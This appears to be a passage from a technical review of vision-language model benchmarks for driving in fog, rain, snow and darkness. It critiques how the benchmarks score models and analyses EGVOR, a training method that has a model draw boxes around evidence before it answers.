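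Wei and colleagues report that many models give box positions as proportions of the image instead of in pixels, and they argue that splitting and resampling the image makes it hard to recover the true box from these. Resizing alone can't be the reason, because a point halfway across an image is still halfway across after the image shrinks. They also credit the good results of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL to processing the whole image at a flexible resolution. But Qwen2-VL-7B scored only 4.5 on detection, so flexible resolution alone isn't enough. When a model gave a box instead of a point, the researchers used the centre of the box, but they don't describe converting any units.

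The ranking is fairer without the two coordinate tasks, so the last column below averages only the other two basic tasks, then averages the four levels as before.

| Model | Location | Detection | Overall | Overall without coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.0 | 7.3 | 61.4 | 66.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 43.1 | 6.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepEyes-7B | 82.4 | 64.6 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.9 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
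| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.8 | 54.5 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 41.4 | 6.3 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.8 | 10.3 | 53.1 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 54.9 |

After the adjustment, Gemini 3.5 Flash moves into first place and InternVL3-78B into second, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B falls behind both InternVL3-8B and GPT-4o. The adjustment is rough because it also removes any real advantage the Qwen models have in locating objects. A better test would state the unit and the image size in the prompt, or convert each model's usual format before scoring.

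### Is perception the weak point?

Wei and colleagues conclude that all existing models share a "Perception-Reasoning Disconnect", in which perception lags well behind reasoning. They cite Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 51% on detection as an example. But that model scored higher on basic perception overall (59.3) than on reasoning (52.3).

Other models do show a large gap, but it shrinks or reverses without the coordinate tasks.

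| Model | Basic perception, all tasks | Basic perception without coordinates | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.6 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.7 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.4 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 41.1 | 58.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.7 | 61.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.3 | 59.1 | 52.3 |

Only the two closed models still do better at reasoning, by 8 points and 4 points.

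Even these differences are hard to interpret, because the levels use different scales. A model that guesses would score 50% on balanced yes/no questions about whether an object is present. On the reasoning questions, a model that always recommends slowing down would get at least 60% on any question where slowing down is the right decision.

For a better test, a tester could use the chains of evidence to check whether the model detected the key vehicle in each image and whether it made the right decision, then count the images in each of the four combinations. Many wrong decisions after correct detections would point to reasoning, and many after missed vehicles would point to perception.

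Asking for a chain of reasoning seemed to help the smaller models most. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning score rose from 41.7 without a chain to 52.3 with one, while GPT-4o's rose from 56.8 to 59.6. But the intermediate steps count for 40% of the score with a chain. Even if Qwen2.5-VL-7B's decisions were right no more often than before, a score of 68% for its steps would explain the whole increase.

### The same image with weather added

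AD²-Bench has no clear-weather copies of its photographs, so its scores can't be used to measure how much the weather lowers performance. WeatherReasonSeg makes this measurement possible for artificial weather. Its task is reasoning segmentation, in which the model receives an indirect query and marks every pixel of the object it refers to. For example, if the query asks for the object that signals when drivers should stop, the model should mark the pixels of a traffic light.

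Du and colleagues tested four methods on ReasonSeg, an existing set of such queries about general scenes, before and after adding weather. The table shows the results for the three methods that use a VLM to interpret the query. Each score is the IoU between the marked pixels and the reference, averaged over images and given as a percentage.

| Method | Weather | Clean | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
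|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-Zero-7B | Fog | 57.5 | 53.9 | 50.9 | 49.9 |
| Seg-Zero-7B | Rain | 57.5 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| Seg-Zero-7B | Snow | 57.5 | 53.1 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| LISA-7B | Fog | 48.7 | 41.8 | 40.7 | 39.4 |
| LISA-7B | Rain | 48.7 | 41.4 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| LISA-7B | Snow | 48.7 | 41.0 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Seg-R1 | Fog | 55.3 | 46.9 | 47.8 | 43.4 |
| Seg-R1 | Rain | 55.3 | 43.9 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
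| Seg-R1 | Snow | 55.3 | 37.7 | 44.2 | 35.4 |

Adding heavy weather lowered scores by 8 to 20 points. The underlying image and the query stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the weather caused the drop.

Seg-R1 did better in moderate weather than in light weather for all three kinds of weather, although Du and colleagues describe a steady decline with severity for every method. LISA-7B declined unevenly, losing about 7 points in light weather and only 2 to 4 more between light and heavy.

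The early drop may come from other changes the weather generator makes to the image, such as smoothing fine detail. Running clean images through the generator with the weather set to zero would test this.

Heavy snow lowered scores the most. Du and colleagues rank fog second and rain third, but heavy rain lowered every method's score slightly more than heavy fog did. The ranking means little because the "heavy" settings for different weather aren't matched for severity. A fair comparison would need a common scale, such as the share of people who can still find the object.

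### Real fog, rain, snow and night

For the real photographs, Du and colleagues wrote new queries about objects in ACDC's street scenes. They also tested SAM2, a segmentation model that doesn't interpret queries, and gave it the correct box around each object.

| Method | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM2, given the correct box | 82.2 | 80.1 | 81.5 | 74.8 |
| Seg-Zero-7B | 40.6 | 35.1 | 36.8 | 28.9 |
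| Seg-R1 | 30.9 | 26.7 | 29.4 | 18.5 |
| Grounded SAM | 23.7 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 11.4 |
| LISA-7B | 18.9 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 14.7 |

Every method scored lowest at night except LISA-7B, which scored lowest in rain. In their discussion, Du and colleagues name fog and night as the most harmful conditions, but all five methods scored highest in fog. The foggy photographs may show emptier roads or larger objects, or the fog may have been thin.

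Du and colleagues take the gap between SAM2 and the other methods as a sign that reasoning is the main bottleneck. However, SAM2 was given the correct box, so the gap reflects everything involved in finding the object. Missing a traffic light because darkness hides its outline is a failure of perception, but it widens the gap just as much as misunderstanding the query. Giving the other methods a plain query such as "the traffic light on the left" would separate perception failures from reasoning failures.

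The main results also don't include scores on ACDC's clear photographs of the same places. Seg-Zero-7B scored 57.5 on clean ReasonSeg images and 40.6 on foggy streets, but the queries, objects and scenes also differ, so some of the gap would probably remain in clear weather.

Scores also depend on the measure used. Du and colleagues report a second score, cumulative IoU, which divides the total overlap across all images by the total combined area, so large objects dominate it. Suppose a method marks 90,000 pixels of a 100,000-pixel bus and nothing outside it. In another image, it misses a 1,000-pixel pedestrian entirely and marks 1,000 other pixels instead. The average IoU is 45%, but the cumulative IoU is 88%.

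One of the paper's main findings is that queries about what an object is for are easier than queries about which object would meet a need, but the size of the gap depends on the metric. In rain, Seg-Zero-7B's cumulative IoU, which gives large objects more weight, was 41.2 on the first kind and 31.8 on the second. Its average IoU was 33.8 and 31.9, so most of the gap in cumulative IoU comes from large objects.

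These results also contain an error. Every query belongs to one of five types, so the overall average must lie between the lowest and highest type averages. At night, Seg-Zero-7B's averages for the five types run from 24.1 to 25.6, but its overall average is 28.9. The rain and snow results have the same problem.

### Recognising snow and recognising an accident

Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues (2026) used video instead of photographs in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather*. Their Autonomous Winter Driving Benchmark (AWDB) has 509 dashcam-style clips, which they sorted into four groups by whether there was snow and whether there was a hazardous event. For each clip, the model fills in a form with a scene description, a field for winter weather and a field for hazardous events.

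The closed and open models identified winter weather with 97% to 99% accuracy and accidents with 51% to 79% accuracy. If about half the clips contained an accident, the weakest model did about as well as random guessing.

Snow usually covers much of the picture in every frame, so a model can recognise it from almost any part of the clip. But an accident may last only a second or two and involve two cars that are small in the picture. Awad and colleagues gave the models either one or five frames per second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres between frames at the lower rate and 3 metres at the higher one, so a short collision could fall between two frames. The higher rate generally improved the descriptions and helped the models fill in the form correctly, especially open models.

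Recognising bad weather is also much easier for models than working out what it hides. In ObsDriveBench, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often misjudged whether a particular object was visible to the camera. A model may therefore report snow correctly but not report that the snow has hidden a car.

The four groups in AWDB allow a useful comparison. If models detect accidents less often in snow than on clear roads, snow may be the cause. But the clips show different accidents, which could also explain the difference.

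### Lanes and layout in ordinary traffic

Models also have difficulty for reasons other than weather. In *RoadBench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on road markings in five Chinese cities, mostly in ordinary conditions. The 3,040 questions use satellite images, photographs from inside cars, or both. The tasks included counting lanes, naming the permitted directions for each lane, and telling main roads from service roads.

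The researchers compared the models with simple rules that don't use the image. For counting lanes, they either always answered two or picked two, three or four at random. The main results include the better of these two rules. For directions, they used a list of typical arrangements based on common knowledge of traffic. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall over the possible numbers of lanes.

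| Task | Images | Best model | Simple rule | Models above the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane count (F1) | Car | 0.52, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 12 of 20 |
| Lane count (F1) | Satellite | 0.36, GPT-5 mini | 0.25 | 10 of 20 |
| Lane count (F1) | Both | 0.40, GPT-5 | 0.25 | 9 of 17 |
| Lane directions | Car | 62.6%, GPT-5 | 60.5% | 1 of 20 |
| Lane directions | Satellite | 66.2%, GPT-5 mini | 58.7% | 1 of 20 |
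| Lane directions | Both | 59.7%, GPT-5 | 58.8% | 1 of 17 |
| Main or service road | Car | 74.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% (chance) | 19 of 20 |

For lane directions, only one model in each setting beat a lookup table. The models received the correct number of lanes with the question, so miscounting doesn't explain this. City roads follow regular patterns, so a model that misreads a faded arrow can easily do worse than one that ignores the arrows. As in DriveBench, much of a respectable-looking score can come from knowing the usual layout.

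On the road-type task, most models were close to chance. Seventeen of the 20 scored between 49% and 61%.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower at counting lanes when given both a car photograph and a satellite image than when given the photograph alone. GPT-5's F1 was 0.50 with the photograph and 0.40 with both images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.52 and 0.37. The satellite image should help, since it shows the whole road, including parts that other cars can block in the photograph. Matching the two views seems difficult enough to cancel that benefit, although the paired images may also come from harder roads.

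Some of the lowest scores may again come from formatting. With both images, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored exactly 9.4% on lane directions and had identical results on the other error measure, though Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 55% on the car photographs. Zhang and colleagues retried up to six times when a reply was empty or in the wrong format, then recorded a zero or an empty answer, so the matching scores may mean that both models failed to give usable answers.

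The models also struggled to give coordinates. In one task, they had to correct a faulty map line by returning the positions of junctions. Almost all the points they gave were off by more than 10% of the image's size. Zhang and colleagues note that the models may misunderstand the layout or just be bad at writing precise numbers.

Their photographs include two harder groups, 175 taken in poor light and 46 with obscured lane markings. Poor light lowered the scores of GLM-4.5V, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though less for the stronger models. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did substantially better than usual when the markings were obscured.

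The researchers kept a photograph with hidden markings only if a person could still work out the lanes in another way, for example from an overhead sign. Large signs are easier to read than worn arrows, so this selection made the questions easier, and the results don't show that hiding the markings helps. The expert audit of AD²-Bench may have had a similar effect on its images of severe weather.

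### What a larger model gains

On AD²-Bench, a tenfold increase in model size raised scores by about 5 or 6 points. Qwen2.5-VL scored 55.0, 59.3 and 60.7 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. InternVL3 scored 54.8, 57.4 and 60.2 with 8, 38 and 78 billion. The gains are similar without the coordinate tasks.

In RoadBench, larger models did not always score higher. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on lane directions in photographs taken from cars rose from 16% with 7 billion parameters to 47% with 72 billion, which is still below the lookup table. With the same increase in size, its F1 for counting lanes in satellite images fell from 0.24 to 0.20. GPT-5 mini beat the full GPT-5 at both counting lanes and identifying their directions in satellite images.

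Training on the task helped more than size did. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on RoadBench's training set, it scored 83% on road types and 68% on lane directions in car photographs, better than all 20 models without that training. It still counted lanes in those photographs less accurately than GPT-5 did.

Some of that improvement may come from learning which layouts are common in these five cities. Testing the trained model without the images, or on roads in another country, would show how much it had learned about reading the markings.

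### Clean comparisons and newer models

The tests differ in what they can show about the effect of bad conditions.

| Test | Comparison with good conditions | Newest models or date |
|---|---|---|
| AD²-Bench | None for accuracy | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5-9B |
| WeatherReasonSeg, artificial weather | Same image and query | Seg-Zero-7B, Seg-R1 (2025) |
| WeatherReasonSeg, real weather | None in the main results | Seg-Zero-7B, Seg-R1 (2025) |
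| AWDB | Different clips without snow | Published January 2026 |
| RoadBench | Different photographs in better light | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL |

For AD²-Bench, Wei and colleagues compare clear and adverse weather on one measure, the average entropy of the words a model writes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's entropy rose from 0.59 in clear conditions to 1.03 in adverse ones, so the model was less certain. The increase doesn't show how many more answers it got wrong, since a model can become less certain without changing its answer.

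Darkness looks like the most consistent problem in real photographs. Most methods in WeatherReasonSeg scored lowest in the dark, including SAM2 when given the correct box, and poor light lowered scores in RoadBench. The order of fog, rain and snow varies between tests, and severity is too loosely controlled to rank them. The differences between tasks are clearer. Models do well when the evidence fills the picture, as snow does, and badly when the answer depends on a single small or partly hidden object or on the arrangement of thin markings.

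None of these tests includes path planning. A model might describe a foggy street correctly and still steer badly, or miss a detail that would not have changed its route. Testing whether accurate answers go with good planning would require the same model to do both tasks from the same degraded images.

The tables also predate the GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude 5 models. Gemini-3.8-Flash did well on Kang and colleagues' questions about general scenes, so current models may well score higher on these street scenes too.

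## Training a model to locate evidence before answering

On AD²-Bench, a tenfold increase in size raised an open model's score by about 5 or 6 points. Wei and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 12.7 points, from 55.0 to 67.7, without making the model larger. They trained it to draw a box around each piece of evidence and describe what is inside before answering. They call both the method and the trained model EGVOR (Evidence-Grounded Visual Reasoning).

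### Earlier models that point

Several groups had already trained models to select regions of an image, and their methods differ mainly in what the training checks. Visual CoT (2024) includes annotations of the visual evidence behind each reasoning step, according to *Answer with Evidence* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). *VGR* (2025) combines written reasoning chains, a detection loss that penalises inaccurate boxes, and a step that feeds image features from a chosen region back into the model. Using all three worked best, but versions missing any one of them still beat the model they started from.

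*DeepEyes* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a reward determines which become more likely. The model learns to crop and enlarge parts of the image without first being trained on worked examples. Pixel-Reasoner also learns to crop through reinforcement learning, with an incentive to explore. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier reinforcement learning methods supervised only the final answer. If a question is about a turning car, for example, the model gets the same reward for cropping empty road as for cropping the car, as long as its answer is right.

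Their own model, TreeVGR, is the closest predecessor of EGVOR. It starts from the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learns from 37,000 examples with reference boxes, using the two IoU rewards for coverage and precision. It writes coordinates as text and never receives a crop. Wei and colleagues leave TreeVGR out of their comparison tables, but the two papers report similar gains over the base model:

| Test | TreeVGR | EGVOR |
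|---|---|---|
| TreeBench | +13.4 | +14.3 |
| V* | +16.8 | +17.6 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | +12.6 | +13.1 |

The difference on TreeBench is about four questions out of 405. Rewarding box overlap therefore seems to account for most of EGVOR's gains on these three tests. Neither paper reports an AD²-Bench score for TreeVGR, so it is unclear whether EGVOR's additional rewards matter more in bad weather.

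### Locate, attend, describe

EGVOR builds its answer from evidence atoms. Each atom has three parts,

$$a_t = \langle b_t, h_t, c_t \rangle,$$

where $b_t$ is a box, $h_t$ is a summary of the image features inside it and $c_t$ is a description. For a given image and question, the probability of the next atom is

$$P(a_t \mid a_{<t}) = P(b_t \mid a_{<t})\; P(h_t \mid b_t)\; P(c_t \mid h_t, a_{<t}).$$

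In the U-turn photograph, the model would first write a box around the distant car (locate). It would then pool the features inside that box, with everything outside set to zero (attend), and write something like "a dark car turning across the road" (describe). The next atom could cover the lane the car is about to enter, and the model would give its decision last.

Wei and colleagues show an example in which the task was to count the vehicles on a rainy street. EGVOR listed six cars with coordinates and correctly answered six. Gemini 2.5 Pro described five, from a silver Volvo in the foreground to a white pickup or van in the distance. A reader can check EGVOR's count box by box, but would have to search the photograph to find the car Gemini missed.

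In theory, the box helps by limiting where the model can look. If a street contains 32 candidate objects, the uncertainty about which one the model is focusing on can be as high as $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. A box that contains only two of them reduces the maximum to 1 bit. But a box around two irrelevant parked cars reduces it just as much, so, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, the bound is useful only if the box is in the right place.

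The middle step is the least clear part of the method. The encoder has already mixed information between patches, so zeroing everything outside the box doesn't fully remove the surroundings. Wei and colleagues don't explain how the pooled features enter the language model, and their training template contains only reasoning text, boxes and descriptions. They define a loss that would pull the model's attention into the box, but they call it conceptual and do not optimise it, so EGVOR may still attend to the whole image when it writes its description.

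### Learning the format, with planted mistakes

Training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce 40,000 example chains token by token. Wei and colleagues took these from the VGR training data, keeping only chains with several boxes. They converted the coordinates from fractions of the image to pixels and expanded descriptions that were too sparse.

In 5,000 of the chains, they planted a wrong box, followed by a statement that the box seems wrong and then the correct box. This is meant to teach the model to recover from its own mistakes, which a model trained only on perfect chains never practises.

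However, the loss as printed covers every token in the chain, including the planted box, so one chain in eight also trains the model to make the mistake. Leaving the wrong box out of the loss would avoid this. The planted boxes are also random, so many are probably easier to reject than a plausible error, such as a parked car that resembles the turning one. Wei and colleagues don't report how often the trained model corrects a wrong box or abandons a right one.

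*ReGround* (2026) also teaches a model to diagnose its reasoning and re-examine the image, but limits the reasoning text to what the model itself would write. This should make the errors in training more like those the model makes in use.

### Rewards for a group of answers

The second stage is reinforcement learning on another 40,000 examples. Three quarters are harder cases that Gemini 2.5 Pro selected from the V* training data. The rest are 5,000 drone photographs from VisDrone and 5,000 driving scenes from nuScenes.

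Wei and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's answers with one another. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each receives a reward $r_i$. Guan and colleagues give the standard formula for an answer's advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group (a tiny constant prevents division by zero). Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four answers earn 3, 2, 2 and 1, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

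Wei and colleagues print a different formula, which weights each answer by $\exp(r_i/\beta)$ divided by the sum of these values over the group. With $\beta$ = 1, the same four answers get weights of 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07, so even the worst answer gets a small push upwards. This is not standard GRPO, though the practical difference may be modest, since making one answer more likely leaves less probability for the others.

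The reward for an answer is the sum of five parts:

- **Location:** how well the boxes match the reference boxes.
- **Description:** how similar each description is to the reference, as rated by GPT-5.2, which is also the benchmark's judge.
- **Reasoning path:** how closely the reasoning follows one of three reference versions, plus a check that the tags are in order.
- **Answer:** 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0.
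- **Box format:** 1 if every box is complete and has its corners in the right order, otherwise 0.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the three reference paths. One starts from visible details, another from general knowledge of such scenes, and the third from a hypothesis that the model then checks. Wei and colleagues' diversity reward counts only the path that the model's reasoning matches most closely. A model can earn the full reward by following the same path every time, so the reward allows variety but does not encourage it. *H-GRPO* (2026) instead divides the reasoning into sub-questions, each with its own answer and evidence, and rewards the match between these triplets and a reference set.

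Adding the rewards also lets good evidence outweigh a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the location and description rewards each run from 0 to 1. A correct answer that scores 0.2 for location and 0.3 for description earns 1.5 in total, while a wrong answer that scores 0.9 for both earns 1.8. Rewarding the wrong answer more may help the model learn to locate evidence, but it can reinforce a bad decision. *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the model a bonus for consulting the image again only if its final answer is correct.

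### Partial credit for a near miss

IoU is a poor training signal when a model is still far from its target. If four predicted boxes all miss a small car, each has an IoU of 0, whether it misses by one car width or half the image. Their advantages are then zero, so the model learns nothing about location from that group.

Wei and colleagues therefore treat each box as a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the box, with a spread of half its width and height. They measure the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two curves, which can be thought of as the effort of moving and reshaping one into the other. For boxes with centres $(x_p, y_p)$ and $(x_g, y_g)$, widths $w_p$ and $w_g$, and heights $h_p$ and $h_g$, it is

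$$W = \sqrt{(x_p-x_g)^2 + (y_p-y_g)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(w_p-w_g)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(h_p-h_g)^2},$$

and the score is $e^{-W/C}$. They say that they set the constant $C$ to suit the data but don't give its value. The table uses $C$ = 100 and a reference box 40 pixels wide and 20 high.

| Predicted box | IoU | Wasserstein score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels too far right, 5 too low | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Right centre, twice the width and height | 0.25 | 0.80 |
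| Right size, 60 pixels to the side | 0 | 0.55 |
| Right size, 300 pixels to the side | 0 | 0.05 |

The score differs between the last two boxes, so the model gets credit for moving closer. However, it is lenient near the target. A box with four times the correct area still scores 0.80, so a model has little to gain from tightening it.

The location reward combines two averages of this score. The first covers the critical objects and uses the best box for each, so it rewards coverage. The second covers the boxes the model drew, and should reward precision:

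$$\frac{1}{|\tau_b|}\sum_{b \in \tau_b}\; \max_{o}\big(\text{sgn}(\omega_o)\,\mathcal{A}(b, b_o)\big).$$

Here $\tau_b$ is the set of predicted boxes, $\mathcal{A}$ is the Wasserstein score and $b_o$ is the reference box of object $o$. The sign is +1 for critical objects and −1 for everything else. Wei and colleagues match each predicted box to its closest object, so a box on a distractor should lose points.

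As printed, the formula doesn't do this. Suppose the model draws a perfect box around a parked car, 300 pixels from a turning car of the same size. The parked car contributes −1 and the turning car +0.05. The maximum is +0.05, so the penalty disappears. Because the score for a critical object is always above zero, the penalty can never apply in an image that contains one. A stray box still lowers the average, but a box on a parked car lowers it no more than a box on empty road at the same distance from the target. Finding the closest object first and then applying its sign would fix the formula, and the training code may already work that way.

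### What each part of the training added

Wei and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested the model after each. The scores are percentages.

| Training so far | AD²-Bench | V* | TreeBench | TreeBench mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 55.0 | 71.2 | 37.0 | – |
| Fine-tuning on chains | 59.6 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 24.4 |
| + answer reward | 61.2 | 86.4 | 40.2 | 27.7 |
| + location reward | 65.5 | 90.8 | 49.9 | 43.8 |
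| + description reward | 66.1 | 91.1 | 50.8 | 44.2 |
| + path reward | 67.7 | 91.9 | 51.3 | 45.0 |

On TreeBench, the location reward added nearly 10 points after the answer reward had added nothing. On AD²-Bench, fine-tuning and the location reward contributed about equally, while the description reward, which is meant to handle features blurred by bad weather, added only 0.6 points. These gains depend partly on the order in which the rewards were introduced, because a later reward has less left to improve.

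The fine-tuning stage teaches boxes and step-by-step reasoning together, so the table doesn't show how much the same reasoning would help without the boxes. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) made this comparison with Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. Reasoning with points or boxes beat reasoning in text alone on two counting tests and four spatial ones, and on the spatial tests the small model matched or sometimes surpassed the 27-billion-parameter version. Points worked well for counting, while on spatial questions boxes gained most from a reward for accurate location.

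Wei and colleagues also took the location reward apart.

| Location reward | AD²-Bench | TreeBench | TreeBench mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, answer reward only | 61.2 | 40.2 | 27.7 |
| Coverage, unweighted | 3.4 | 1.1 | 77.9 |
| Coverage, weighted by importance | 40.3 | 34.5 | 39.5 |
| Precision only | 58.2 | 45.8 | 20.5 |
| Weighted coverage and precision | 65.5 | 49.9 | 43.8 |

Rewarding coverage alone reduced the model's accuracy to far below guessing. Wei and colleagues attribute this to oversized boxes, but their location score makes that unlikely. With $C$ = 100, a box around an entire image of 1,600 by 900 pixels scores about 0.0001 for a small car at its centre, so drawing one would have earned the model almost no reward unless $C$ was much larger. Accuracy this low suggests that the model had stopped giving readable answers, perhaps because it kept listing boxes.

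The table also weakens the claim that better boxes lead to better answers. The version trained on precision alone had the lowest mIoU and the second-highest TreeBench accuracy. Weighted coverage nearly doubled the mIoU but resulted in much lower accuracy, perhaps because extra boxes distracted the model from the question.

### How much better the trained model is

EGVOR has the highest overall score on AD²-Bench, but that ranking depends on the two coordinate tasks. The third column below excludes those tasks, as in the earlier comparison of existing models.

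| Model | Overall | Without coordinates | Relations | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGVOR, from Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 62.8 | 68.0 |
| EGVOR, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.7 | 66.3 | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 69.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 60.2 | 65.4 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0 | 60.7 | 56.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 | 54.9 | 45.9 | 52.3 |

Without the coordinate tasks, the first version of EGVOR is level with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scores higher on relations and on reasoning about events. EGVOR's gain over its base model falls only slightly, from 12.7 points to 11.4. That is still a large improvement for a model of this size, and about twice what Qwen2.5-VL gained from a tenfold increase in size.

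The method also worked on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, where fine-tuning raised the score from 59.0 to 64.6 and reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.4. More of this gain came from the coordinate tasks. The detection score rose from 37.0 to 68.5, and excluding the coordinate tasks reduces the overall improvement from 10.4 points to 7.7. The fine-tuning chains give every box in pixels, the format the benchmark seems to expect, so the model may have learned to use the right units as well as to locate objects more accurately.

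It is less certain that writing out the evidence while answering helps. On the reasoning questions, EGVOR scored 65.7 when it was not asked for a chain and 67.4 when it was. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 41.7 and 52.3. Training therefore helped more without the chain (24 points) than with it (15 points). EGVOR may write boxes even when not asked, which would explain the small difference between its two scores. Blocking the boxes at test time would show whether writing them helps the model answer.

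The version built on Qwen3.5-9B reached 54.1% on TreeBench, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had an mIoU of 51.3%. Fine-tuning alone lowered its accuracy on questions about contact and occlusion from 53.7% to 41.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.0%. TreeBench has only about 41 such questions, so the drop amounts to five answers.

In nine of the ten TreeBench categories, the first version's score doesn't match any whole number of correct answers. Judging by the other models' scores, there are 13 questions about materials, so seven correct answers would give 53.8% and eight would give 61.5%. The reported score is 54.4%. Averaging over many runs could produce such scores, but Wei and colleagues say they removed randomness from the models' output. The Qwen3.5-9B version's scores all match whole numbers of correct answers.

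Training the model to produce boxes did not harm its other abilities. The first version gained between 0.2 and 10.6 points on nine general tests, which covered spatial judgment, hallucination, diagrams and charts, among other things. Prompting the base model to reason step by step raised its score only to 57.5 and lengthened its average answer from 120 to 345 tokens. EGVOR averaged 212 tokens after fine-tuning and 144 after reinforcement learning. Its shorter answers are a practical advantage over ordinary written reasoning because a driver-assistance system needs to answer briefly.

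Both AD²-Bench and EGVOR's training set include nuScenes scenes, which complicates the result. Wei and colleagues don't describe removing shared images, and even if there were none, the model would have been trained on images from the same cameras and cities. Scoring AD²-Bench's other images separately would show whether this matters.

The training data also don't target bad weather. The descriptions of the VGR, V*, VisDrone and nuScenes examples mention small objects, crowding and occlusion, but not selection for rain or fog. EGVOR improved about as much on V* and MME-RealWorld-Lite, which don't focus on adverse conditions, as on AD²-Bench. It probably got better at finding small objects in general, which helps in rain, rather than at reading degraded images.

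### Certainty in bad weather

Wei and colleagues treat a small gap between a model's token entropy in clear and in adverse conditions as a sign of robustness.

| Model | Clear | Adverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.585 | 1.027 | 0.442 |
| With step-by-step prompt | 1.382 | 1.886 | 0.505 |
| EGVOR after fine-tuning | 1.035 | 1.397 | 0.362 |
| EGVOR after reinforcement learning | 0.758 | 1.036 | 0.278 |

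EGVOR was no more certain than the base model in bad weather. The gap between clear and bad weather narrowed because EGVOR was less certain in clear weather, where entropy rose from 0.585 for the base model to 0.758. Reinforcement learning, the second training stage, lowered entropy in both conditions, reversing much of the increase from fine-tuning.

Token entropy is also hard to compare between models that write different kinds of output. EGVOR's output contains many tags and coordinates, and the entropy of a digit in a coordinate has little to do with doubt about whether a car is turning. A small gap isn't necessarily desirable either, because a well-calibrated model should become less certain when fog hides the evidence. Accuracy in both conditions and the AUROC of the model's confidence would together be better measures of its robustness.

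EGVOR has no reward for declining to answer. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to decline when the evidence was hidden. In 7.5% of their 13,000 questions, they covered the evidence with noise or a patch from elsewhere in the image, and the correct answer was that the question was unanswerable. They made the same edits to irrelevant regions of other images so the model couldn't treat an edit as a sign to abstain. The model scored 70.7% on HaloQuest, a hallucination test, but only 31.7% when trained without the unanswerable questions. A similar set of questions, with fog or glare over the evidence, would suit street scenes.

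### Boxes before or after the answer

Guan and colleagues tested whether it matters that the evidence comes first, using photographs from roadside cameras. They trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same questions. One wrote its answer and then the supporting boxes, and the other wrote the boxes first. They then checked how often a number stated in the answer matched the number of boxes.

| Version | Number matches boxes | Box F1 | Answer and boxes both right |
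|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 26.6% | 52.2 | 46.3% |
| Answer first, number corrected afterwards | 99.9% | 52.2 | 40.2% |
| Boxes first | 93.7% | 73.0 | 51.2% |
| Boxes first, then reinforcement learning | 97.9% | 75.6 | 55.5% |

The second row is a control in which a program replaced each stated number with the number of boxes. This made the output consistent but more often wrong. Since a program can make the output consistent without making it more accurate, the better boxes in the third row are the more important result. Training was also necessary. When Guan and colleagues only prompted the answer-first model to write its boxes first, it produced more than 57,000 false boxes and about 6,000 correct ones.

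The answers improved much less. Measures of the answer text barely differed between the two orders. On a separate test of counting cars in car parks, a model trained to give only the number was off by 2.48 cars on average. One that drew every box first was off by 2.51, which reinforcement learning reduced to 2.46. Drawing the boxes made the count possible to check but barely changed its accuracy.

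The reinforcement learning stage needs no reference boxes, which are expensive to draw. The model answers each question six times. Boxes that appear in at least two answers form a shared set, and each answer earns a reward for covering that set. The resulting F1 of 75.6 equals that of two methods trained with reference boxes.

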